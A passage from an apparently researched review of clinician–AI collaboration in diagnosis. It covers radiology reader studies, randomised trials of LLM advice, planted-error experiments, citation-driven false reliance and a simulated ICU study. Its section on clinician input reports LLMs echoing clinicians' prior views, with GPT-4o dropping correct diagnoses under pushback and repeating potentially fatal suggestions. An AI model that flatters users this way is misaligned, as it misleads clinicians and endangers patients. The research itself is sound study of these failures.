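An abstract task could exaggerate the problem, because real patients come with a history, other illnesses and test results, any of which might expose a false label. It could equally understate the problem, because real outcomes arrive late and are hard to interpret, which gives clinicians much worse feedback than these physicians had. The experiments show that physicians can fail to learn from clear evidence against a label, but they can't show how often this happens in a hospital.

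### When two pieces of evidence overlap

A radiologist has a trained reading of the image to set against a model's prediction, so the radiologist must combine the two. The standard method uses odds and likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the number of times more common a finding is among patients with a disease than among patients without it. If two findings are independent given the patient's true condition, then:

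final odds = initial odds × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio

Suppose 100 of 2,500 patients have a disease, so the initial odds are 100 to 2,400, or 1 to 24. A radiologist sees a certain shadow in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 4. A model flags 60% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, a ratio of 6. For a patient with both, multiplying the ratios gives 24, so the final odds are 24 to 24, a 50% chance of disease.

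The multiplication is correct only if the model flags patients with the shadow as often as those without it, both among sick patients and among healthy ones. But the model may be responding to the shadow, as in the second row below, where it flags only patients who have one.

| | Sick patients with both signs | Healthy patients with both signs | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
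| Independent signs | 48 | 48 | 24 | 50% |
| Model flags only patients with the shadow | 60 | 240 | 6 | 20% |

The model is equally accurate in both rows, but in the second, the radiologist has already used most of the model's evidence. The shadow alone put the risk at 14%, and the flag should raise it only to 20%. A radiologist who multiplies 4 by 6 counts the shadow twice and arrives at 50%.

### How radiologists combined the two

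In the experiment described earlier, Agarwal and colleagues found that a model's predictions gave radiologists no benefit on average. They also measured how the radiologists weighed the predictions against other evidence. The 227 radiologists gave probabilities for findings on chest X-rays from 324 patients, with or without the predictions and with or without the clinical history. The model used only the X-ray images. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the average opinion of five chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

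The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and they took its predictions into account: seeing them reduced the average gap between the radiologists' assessments and the model's by 18%. The radiologists did not benefit overall because the predictions helped when the model was confident that a disease was absent but did harm when it was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to the readings in which the same radiologist had assessed the same X-ray with and without the model:

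log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the prediction) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

A rational reader has b and d both equal to 1, and uses a likelihood ratio that accounts for what they already learned from their own reading. The formula fitted best when the researchers assumed that the radiologists did not account for this. In that version b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the prediction far less weight than their own reading. These weights apply to log odds, so the 0.26 can't be compared with the pathologists' average weight of advice of about 0.5.

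The two errors can partly cancel out. In the example, a radiologist with these weights would give the flagged patient a 25% chance of disease. The correct figure is 50% if the signs are independent, but slightly below 25% if the model flags only patients with the shadow. Agarwal and colleagues show that a reader who allows for the overlap but gives a prediction too little weight only loses some of its benefit. A reader who doesn't allow for the overlap can do worse with a prediction than without one.

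Radiologists who treat the model's prediction as independent of what they see in the X-ray can move their estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and the model usually gives a probability of about 70% for an X-ray with a shadow as clear as this one, but this time it gives 30%. That is higher than the average patient's risk, but a radiologist who has already seen the shadow should lower their estimate, because 30% is well below what the model usually gives for such a shadow. The radiologists in the experiment tended to raise their estimates when the model gave between 20% and 60%, although on average they should have lowered them. The researchers calculated that treating the prediction as independent evidence pointed the wrong way in 23% of readings. In those readings, the model's predictions moved radiologists' estimates about 4 percentage points further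 from the specialists' answer.

These calculations depend on the researchers' estimate of the rational answer, made without knowing exactly what each radiologist had noticed. The formula may also be too simple. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 US residents to judge from photographs whether people were over 21, then showed them an AI system's verdict. The participants moved furthest when the verdict contradicted a belief they were nearly certain of. The formula implies that they should move less in such cases: evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 moves a belief of 50% by 25 percentage points, but a belief of 5% by only 9. Two other rules fitted the participants' answers better. The participants were not clinicians and saw a verdict without a probability, so the study doesn't overturn the radiology result, but it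 is a reason to treat 0.26 as a rough summary.

Distrust of the model probably wasn't the main reason the radiologists gave its predictions too little weight. Only 16% of those who completed a closing survey thought the model was inaccurate. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight because they were overconfident in their own judgement. The physicians in the invented-disease experiments had no expertise to be overconfident about, which may be why, unlike the radiologists, they gave the AI label too much weight. No experiment has tested this explanation by giving the same clinicians both kinds of task.

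### Whether to show the prediction at all

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should send most X-rays either to the model alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. In their data, the model alone did better when it predicted with high confidence that a disease was absent, and radiologists alone did better when the model's prediction was uncertain. Their analysis uses an image model published in 2019 and considers one condition at a time. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew that the easy cases had already been sent to the model.

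Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a similar result theoretically. They assume that people always treat a prediction as independent evidence. If little of the model's information overlaps with the person's, showing the prediction always helps. With more overlap, a weak model does harm and a stronger one may help. With a great deal of overlap, showing the prediction is never the best choice. Developers could reduce this overlap by training models to concentrate on information that the human is not already using, as Alex Moehring, who worked on the radiology experiment, proposes on the website of MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy. Such a model might be less accurate on its own and still be more useful to a radiologist.

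### Which radiologists benefit

If some radiologists use predictions well, a hospital could show predictions only to them. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024), Yu, Moehring and colleagues looked for such radiologists. They studied 140 radiologists from the same experiment, so their results are not independent confirmation. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and previous use of AI did not predict who benefited. Radiologists who did poorly without the model did not reliably gain more from it either.

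That last result depends on measuring radiologists' skill and their improvement on separate cases. A radiologist who reads an X-ray unusually badly by chance will probably do better on it the second time, with or without a model. If researchers use the same readings to measure both skill and improvement, weak radiologists will seem to benefit most. Yu and colleagues found a strong association between lower skill and greater improvement when they used the same cases for both measures, but it was no longer statistically significant when they used separate ones.

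The size of the model's error mattered much more. When a prediction was within 20 percentage points of the specialists' answer, the radiologists' average error fell by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by 17 points, but this happened in only 371 of well over 170,000 assessments. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a psychological mechanism from this pattern, because large errors also tend to occur on particular kinds of case.

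In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) found a clearer pattern among all 227 radiologists by also considering whether their confidence matched their accuracy. Less accurate radiologists gained more from the model than others with a similar gap between confidence and accuracy, and radiologists with smaller gaps gained more than others who were equally accurate. This fits the explanation that overconfidence makes people use advice badly. But a hospital couldn't use the pattern to decide who should see predictions, because a typical difference in either trait went with a difference of only about half a percentage point in improvement, and the link with confidence was not statistically significant under two alternative measures.

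The experiment also couldn't show whether radiologists would improve with practice. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. The falling rejection rate alone can't show whether they had learned when to believe the software or had stopped checking its findings.

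In the chest X-ray experiment, when radiologists read an X-ray again at least two weeks after seeing the model's prediction, their answers no longer moved towards it. This is some reassurance that the influence doesn't last, but it tests memory of a single prediction, whereas Vicente and Matute's participants saw the same kind of error repeatedly.

### When an LLM repeats the clinician's opinion

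Unlike an image model's prediction, an LLM's answer can change with what the doctor thinks. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), researchers gave LLMs fixed clinical evidence about patients and changed only an earlier estimate of each patient's risk of needing a ventilator, from 10% up to 90%. The LLMs' new estimates moved with the earlier ones, and misleading earlier estimates increased their errors. Some movement is reasonable, because an earlier estimate may reflect information missing from the notes. But a doctor who types in a suspicion may get it back in more confident language and mistake it for a second opinion.

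Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, argue that hospitals should check whether an LLM and their clinicians make mistakes on the same cases before they adopt it. Clinicians would first diagnose a set of past cases alone, and the LLM would diagnose the same cases separately. Their invented example has 1,000 cases:

| | LLM right | LLM wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
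| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinician is wrong on 9.5% of cases and the LLM on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 7 cases, but both are wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer on all 15, they are wrong 1.7% of the time when they agree, about twice the 0.8% that a clinician who assumed independent errors would expect. Agreement still justifies more confidence than the clinician's judgment alone, but less than it would if the errors were independent.

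The proposed audit would be hard to pass. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting an LLM if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance, and requiring more cases if the result is too uncertain to tell. They calculate that a clinician and an LLM with independent errors would pass 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts check that many cases, let alone repeat the work after every update. A smaller audit could still show which kinds of case both the clinician and the LLM get wrong.

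There is some evidence that doctors and LLMs make different errors. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 vignettes in which doctors' mistakes differed more from LLMs' mistakes than the LLMs' mistakes did from each other. But an LLM can lose this advantage if it reads the doctor's opinion first. They also cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial, in which the LLM included every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered second and in 3% when it answered first. A doctor who wants a separate opinion should therefore keep their own diagnosis out of the prompt and write it down before reading the answer.

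## Randomised experiments with language-model advice

A risk score is a single claim about a patient, whereas an LLM's advice may name the right diagnosis but misstate the evidence for it and leave out an urgent test. The clinician can also question or dispute the advice, and what they type partly determines the next answer. Sánchez warns that fluent, assured language can convey more confidence than the output deserves, though none of the studies in the review tested this directly.

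Most of the randomised experiments use vignettes. Doctors typically write down possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the next steps. Graders who don't know which group a doctor was in then mark the answers against a rubric. A score of 75% therefore means three quarters of the available marks, not that 75% of the diagnoses were right.

### The GPT-4 trials

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose up to six cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use ordinary reference sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

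Goh's team suggested that the physicians lacked skill in writing prompts, and about a third had never used generative AI before. Another possibility is that doctors use an LLM mostly to look things up. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians work through complex cases. The clinicians readily gave the model the details of a case, but then scanned its answer for a single point that confirmed their view and moved on.

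Rahdari and colleagues also describe a second trial by Goh's team, published in 2025, in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients. This time the physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. They also spent longer on each case, which may explain part of the difference. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the physicians who used it.

These trials are now mainly of historical interest as measures of what an LLM can add, because GPT-4 is several generations old.

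### Whether the clinician or the model answers first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), reused the 2024 cases and scoring but changed how clinicians worked with the model. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case itself, compare its analysis with the clinician's and criticise both. Of the 70 US physicians, 27 saw the model's analysis before answering. The other 43 wrote their own answers first, then read the model's and revised.

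Physicians averaged 85% when they saw the model's analysis before answering and 82% when they saw it after giving a first answer. The model alone averaged 87%. The 43 physicians who saw the analysis second had averaged 75% on their first answers, using ordinary reference sources. Their improvement includes any benefit from looking at the case again. This problem doesn't affect the 85% average, which comes from a separate group.

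Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 2024 trial to their design. They may be right, but only 8% of their participants had never used generative AI, so the physicians were different too. The physicians also had to paste the whole case into the model, so it had all the information.

The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9% higher, a statistically significant difference. This seems to count against asking clinicians to commit to an answer before they see advice. But the model was usually right, so physicians who relied on it heavily would score well. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show which order is safer when the model is wrong. Among the physicians who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose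 in 52 cases after they read the model's answer and fell in 12.

The order also affected the model's answers. The 58 cases mentioned earlier, in which the LLM repeated more of the clinician's diagnoses when it answered second, came from this trial. The model also listed all of the clinician's next steps in 52% of cases when it answered second, compared with 24% when it answered first. This happened even though the model was instructed to disregard the clinician's answers.

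In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), five junior specialists diagnosed 82 difficult hormonal cases alone, then revised their answers after reading the output of PULSE, a medical LLM that searches the research literature. Six other doctors had the output from the start. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the five who read the output afterwards agreed with the model more closely, whereas one might expect seeing its answer first to have that effect. The model's answer was the only new information these five had on the second reading, which may have given it extra weight. With so few doctors, and different people in each group, this is only weak evidence about order.

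### Good suggestions that physicians left out

The gap between what an LLM advises and what doctors do with that advice persisted with a stronger model. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) built cases from real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. In April 2026 they ran a trial with 101 US generalist physicians. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked.

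Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions as appropriate or harmful, with heavier weights for more serious consequences. The score combines precision, the weighted share of a plan's rated actions that are appropriate, with recall, the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the plan includes:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a doctor's plan has 90% precision and 50% recall, for an F1 of 0.64. If the doctor adds suggestions from the model, including a few poor ones, precision might fall to 85% while recall rises to 70%, raising the F1 to 0.77.

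Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that didn't. But not everyone with access used it, and those who did exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case. Those who sent more messages did no better. Physicians left many of the appropriate suggestions in the transcripts out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they actually did, and higher than the model.

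This is good evidence of under-reliance, though the scoring probably exaggerates it. The grading software often counted an action as missing if the physician had implied it without writing it down. A busy doctor may also leave out routine counselling because it seems obvious. Accepting every suggestion works well only while most of them are good, and would offer no protection when the model recommended something dangerous.

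*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review that pooled earlier trials, also found that clinicians using an LLM did not always outperform the LLM alone.

### Planted errors and physicians trained in AI

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's team ran a trial in Pakistan to study over-reliance on an LLM, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary reference sources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

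| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

The adjusted difference in reasoning scores was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The groups' average scores include the three cases in which both groups had unaltered advice. If the two groups scored similarly on those cases, the unadjusted gap on the altered cases was about 23 points.

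Part of the gap in the Pakistan trial may reflect the loss of good advice rather than automation bias, which the trial is often read as measuring. In the altered cases, one group had wrong advice and the other had good advice, so a physician who spotted the error, ignored the recommendation and worked alone would still have missed out on useful help. In Everett's trial, advice raised scores by 7 to 10 points. Losing that much help on half the cases would lower the average by 3 to 5 points, well short of the gap in Pakistan. This estimate is rough because the cases and physicians differed between the trials, but it suggests that the wrong advice did mislead physicians.

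The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. Every participant had received the training, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

### A stated accuracy rate and a traffic light

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half the physicians saw the recommendations alone. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, meant to give them realistic expectations, and a rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. The rating averaged scores from three LLMs of different families.

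Physicians with these additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The effect is encouraging, but the trial tested both additions together, so either could be responsible.

The two additions probably work quite differently. A general accuracy rate gives physicians a reason to be careful but doesn't help them identify which recommendations are wrong. The traffic light can help identify them because it provides a second opinion from three other models, so "nudge" understates what it does.

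That second opinion may be less useful outside the experiment. When researchers change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, other LLMs have a good chance of noticing. They are less likely to notice a mistake that an LLM made itself, because LLMs' errors tend to be more like one another's than like doctors'. If all the models make the same mistake, the light will be green beside a wrong recommendation, and a physician who has learned to trust the light may be worse off than one who never had it. A trial using errors that LLMs made themselves could test this.

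### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Many clinical LLMs now search guidelines and textbooks before they answer and show the passages they used. In principle, citations let a doctor check an answer without repeating all the reasoning behind it.

The main evidence on whether doctors use language-model advice well comes from an August 2026 study of CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. Physicians first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. They marked whether each passage supported the answer, then kept or changed their original choice. CORA used Meta's Llama-4 Scout, a model that hospitals can run on their own computers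 but that was already much weaker than the best available models.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones. Their relative AI reliance was 64.3% and their relative self-reliance 64.6%, which looks balanced. But the averages conceal a large split between answers that seemed to have support and answers that didn't:

| | Switched to CORA's right answer | Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong |
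|---|---|---|
| At least one citation seemed to support CORA | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| No citation seemed to support CORA | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When CORA was wrong, physicians who had the right answer almost always kept it if no citation seemed to support CORA's answer, but gave it up about two times in three if one did. Chanda and colleagues think physicians were accepting passages that covered the right disease or drug but did not establish the specific claim.

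These two rates come from only 25 and 23 decisions. The 95% confidence interval for the lower rate runs from 17% to 53%, so the true rate could be much better or worse than 34.8%. But the two intervals don't overlap, and a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The cause of the gap is less clear because the researchers did not randomly assign good and bad citations. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have been more inclined to mark a passage as supportive. Their ratings would then partly result from their change of mind. Some questions may also have had more plausible wrong answers, which would make both the citation and the answer more persuasive. Because every physician saw citations, the study can't show whether they would have resisted wrong answers better without citations.

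Physicians changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, 17 of them when CORA was wrong. By subtraction, the other six changes came when CORA had agreed with the physician's right answer. Physicians evidently change answers for reasons unrelated to bad advice, but they did so in only about 1% of the cases where both were right. When CORA was wrong, they abandoned 35% of their right answers, so ordinary inconsistency explains little of that rate.

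Trusting citations was sensible on average, but physicians trusted advice too much when it seemed to have support and too little when it didn't. In a subset of questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support in at least one citation, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. The 92% in the table also looks less impressive beside the figure to its left. Where no citation seemed to support CORA, physicians protected 23 right answers by not changing them, but they also kept 33 wrong answers that CORA could have corrected.

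The experiment probably made physicians more attentive to citations than they would be at work, because they had to judge every passage and the software highlighted the relevant sentences. A doctor in a clinic may notice only that an answer has a footnote. The researchers also hid the sources' names, which removed any influence that a well-known guideline's name might have had. Physicians saw only the questions for which the system had classified its evidence as sufficient, fewer than half of the original set.

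Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle the causal question. It would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them, or only share their topic, or with no passages.

### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

An LLM can also explain an answer by setting out its reasoning. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested different formats of LLM advice on 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases, all with a short description and at least one scan. A control group had no help. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

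| Format | Model's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group | Radiologists who gave the model's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was also wrong. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning helps physicians spot errors in the advice.

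The last column gives little support for that conclusion. When the model was wrong, radiologists gave its answer about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. The reasoning clearly did better only than the list of five diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list can seem complete, which discourages people from thinking of a diagnosis that isn't on it.

Much of the benefit could come from the advice itself. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its answers as well as their presentation, and raised its accuracy from 75% to 80% of cases. An analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was right still favoured step-by-step reasoning. But the advantage was no longer significant in an analysis limited to cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. That analysis also excluded the cases where the format could have mattered most,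 so it remains unclear how much of the benefit came from the presentation.

The figures for wrong advice are uncertain. With 20 cases, an accuracy of 80% means only four wrong diagnoses, and the formats gave wrong diagnoses on different cases. The radiologists also did not give an answer before seeing the advice, so some who made the same mistake as the model might have made it anyway.

The step-by-step answers were about three times as long as the plain ones, yet radiologists were no more likely to repeat the errors in them. This is mild evidence against the fear that longer, more fluent prose is in itself more persuasive. It doesn't show that the reasoning accurately described how the model reached its answer, and a clinician who checks a plausible rationale may be checking something that had little to do with that answer.

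### When the clinician's own reasoning is wrong

A clinician's input can cause the model's error. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight models. No clinicians took part in the conversations. In one condition, the prompt included an expert's list of diagnoses that contained the right one. In another, it included a list without the right diagnosis and next steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest.

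The expert's list raised the models' chance of including the right diagnosis in their own lists by an average of 20.4 percentage points, though some of that gain came from copying. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* describes a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in which pooled input from clinicians also improved how LLMs ranked possible diagnoses.

The misleading list lowered the rate at which the models included the right diagnosis by an average of 5.4 points, but the effect varied widely between models. GPT-4o, the model in Qazi's first trial, fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro on its highest reasoning setting was essentially unaffected. Of the suggested next steps that expert raters thought could lead to death, GPT-4o repeated 78% in at least one run, and Gemini 3 Pro on its highest setting repeated 11%.

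Lopez and colleagues then had the simulated clinician dispute the model's diagnosis. GPT-4o switched every time when it was wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, but it also switched 97% of the time when it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. Its agreement was therefore almost no evidence that the clinician was right. In the same two situations, GPT-5 with reasoning switched about 27% and 6% of the time. Its agreement was better evidence, but it usually kept a wrong diagnosis even when the clinician argued for the right one.

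When the prompt included a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" with the clinician's reasoning, GPT-5 without extended reasoning recovered the accuracy it had lost when given the misleading list, and it still benefited from the expert's list. However, the prompt changes tested did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions.

They also ran each case 20 times and kept only the suggestions that appeared in more than half of the runs. Across all the models, this cut the repetition of potentially fatal suggestions from 32% to 5%, but it also removed about a fifth of the helpful ones. That is a substantial loss, since the physicians in Wu's trial already left out so much good advice.

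### What stronger models change

Every model that clinicians used in these experiments now has stronger successors, which give wrong advice less often. Wu and colleagues found that following an LLM's advice directly could cause severe harm in 2.9% of cases with the best system and 24.6% with the worst. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which may be especially hard to notice in a confident and otherwise correct plan. Lopez's results suggest that many newer models are also harder to mislead.

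The earlier formula for the harm rate separates this from clinicians' behaviour. CORA was wrong in 12.5% of decisions. Physicians had been right alone in 52% of those, and they gave up 35% of those right answers:

12.5% × 52% × 35% = 2.3% of all decisions

If a stronger model were wrong in 3% of decisions and nothing else changed, the harm rate would fall to about 0.5%. But the other two figures might also change, because the remaining errors may occur mostly in cases that physicians also find hard, as PulmoFoundation's did, or because physicians may check a more reliable model less.

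There is little direct evidence on how clinicians' responses change as models improve. Physicians made limited use of good advice from GPT-4 in 2024 and from GPT-5.4 in 2026, so under-reliance has not disappeared. For wrong advice, the trials with planted errors are probably more relevant to newer models than the other trials are. Qazi's team chose how often the advice was wrong, so their results depend less on ChatGPT-4o's ability. Scores from the trials that used GPT-4's unaltered output depend directly on that model's ability.

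An older experiment suggests that whether clinicians regard AI as an expert may affect their response to its advice less than one would expect. In *Do as AI Say*, Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians written advice about chest X-rays. Human experts had produced all of it, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when it had the AI label. Wrong advice still lowered physicians' accuracy whichever label it had, so a low opinion of AI gave them no clear protection. Attitudes to AI have changed a good deal since then.

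Most randomised trials of LLM advice have used static written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes this and introduces a live alternative. Like most of the reader studies, the trials also concentrate errors in a short session. In the CORA study, a physician saw about two wrong answers in under half an hour. None of these experiments has tested whether clinicians stay alert when a wrong answer comes only once in weeks of work.

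## Simulated wards and consultations

On a ward, a clinician can examine the patient, check the chart and talk to a nurse before deciding what to do with a model's advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) recreated part of this setting at Imperial College London. One at a time, 38 intensive care physicians entered a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a handover note. A researcher played the nurse and gave standard answers to the physicians' questions.

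Each physician saw six patients with sepsis. After assessing a patient, the physician chose the next hour's doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels). They also said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion. A large screen then showed an AI system's recommended doses with four explanations. The physician chose both doses again and said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

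The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI system. Four of the six were safe. The other two were unsafe, meaning they advised an extreme overdose or underdose of one or both drugs. One of the unsafe recommendations was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. The first patient always came with safe advice so that physicians would start with some trust in the system.

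### How many unsafe recommendations the physicians stopped

The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones. They asked for a senior opinion on about 7 more of the unsafe recommendations, which brings the share they stopped or referred to 92%, and let about 6 through.

The paper's abstract compares the 92% with the 29%, but only the 92% includes requests for help. Physicians asked for help with 36% of patients after seeing safe advice, so if those requests are counted too, they stopped or referred at least 36% of safe recommendations. Unsafe advice did make them more cautious, raising requests for help from 40% before any advice to 57%. Junior physicians asked for help far more often than senior ones (70% against 28%).

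The 83% also depends on how willing the physicians were to stop any recommendation. They stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones, which gives a d′ (the signal detection measure of how well they told the two apart) of about 1.5. A physician with the same d′ who stopped only 10% of safe recommendations would stop about 59% of unsafe ones. Stopping a safe recommendation isn't necessarily a mistake, though, because nobody knows the best doses for a given patient with sepsis, and the physicians' own first choices varied widely for the same patient.

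Unsafe advice still influenced the doses that physicians chose. They changed their vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice, although the weight of advice did not differ significantly between the two. Suppose a physician first plans a dose of 0.10, sees a recommendation of 0.50 and settles on 0.18. The weight of advice is only 0.2, and the physician would probably still stop a machine from giving 0.50, but the patient gets 80% more of the drug than the physician first intended. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which would offer some protection on a real ward.

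For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to persuade the physician not to stop it. Two of the 38 physicians (5%), both junior, had intended to stop the recommendation but now accepted it. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1.5% to 17%. A senior colleague, or a charge nurse like the one in Nevada, might be more persuasive than a nurse reading from a script.

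### Where the physicians looked

The 38 physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for only 19 of them. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Physicians averaged 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe.

The four explanations appeared together on the screen. One described in words how much better the model rated its chosen doses than the alternatives. Another gave the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death. A third listed the five pieces of patient data that had most influenced the recommendation, and the fourth listed the three past patients who had most influenced the model's training.

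Clinicians did not clearly look at the explanations more when the advice was unsafe. The average was 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. This difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real one. Nagendran and colleagues attribute the extra attention to the screen during unsafe advice almost entirely to the recommendation itself. But if 94 and 75 are averages for each explanation, the four explanations together account for about 76 of the 258 extra fixations, or 30%.

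This was also a weak test of whether explanations help physicians reject bad advice. For each patient, the researchers used the same explanations with the safe and unsafe doses, so physicians couldn't tell from the explanations alone which dose they were seeing.

Physicians' ratings of how useful an explanation was did not match how much they looked at it. They rated the display of past patients only 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.2 for the explanations in general. Yet relative to its size on the screen, they looked at it more than any other explanation, about six times as much as chance would predict. For the list of influential data, the figure was about three times. This is probably because reading about three patients takes longer than looking at a simple chart.

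Festor and colleagues found that physicians did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin after unsafe advice than after safe advice. The researchers saw no outward sign that physicians were trying to work out why the recommendation might be unsafe. But the physicians had just assessed the patient and might have remembered what they needed. A physician who knows that a patient's blood pressure is high can reject a large dose of a drug that raises it without checking the monitor again.

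The missing gaze data make these results less representative. Senior physicians made up 55% of the full group but only 32% of those with usable data. The eye-tracking results therefore mostly describe junior physicians, who may use a chart or an explanation differently.

### What gaze can reveal about thought

Eye tracking records where people look, which they often can't report accurately, but not what they notice or conclude. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* recounts an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 83% of the radiologists missed it. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked straight at it.

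Looking more at the evidence doesn't guarantee a better decision either. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), 56 medical students and doctors judged whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI advice was wrong on six. Half the participants could open a card listing which part of the X-ray to check and what to look for.

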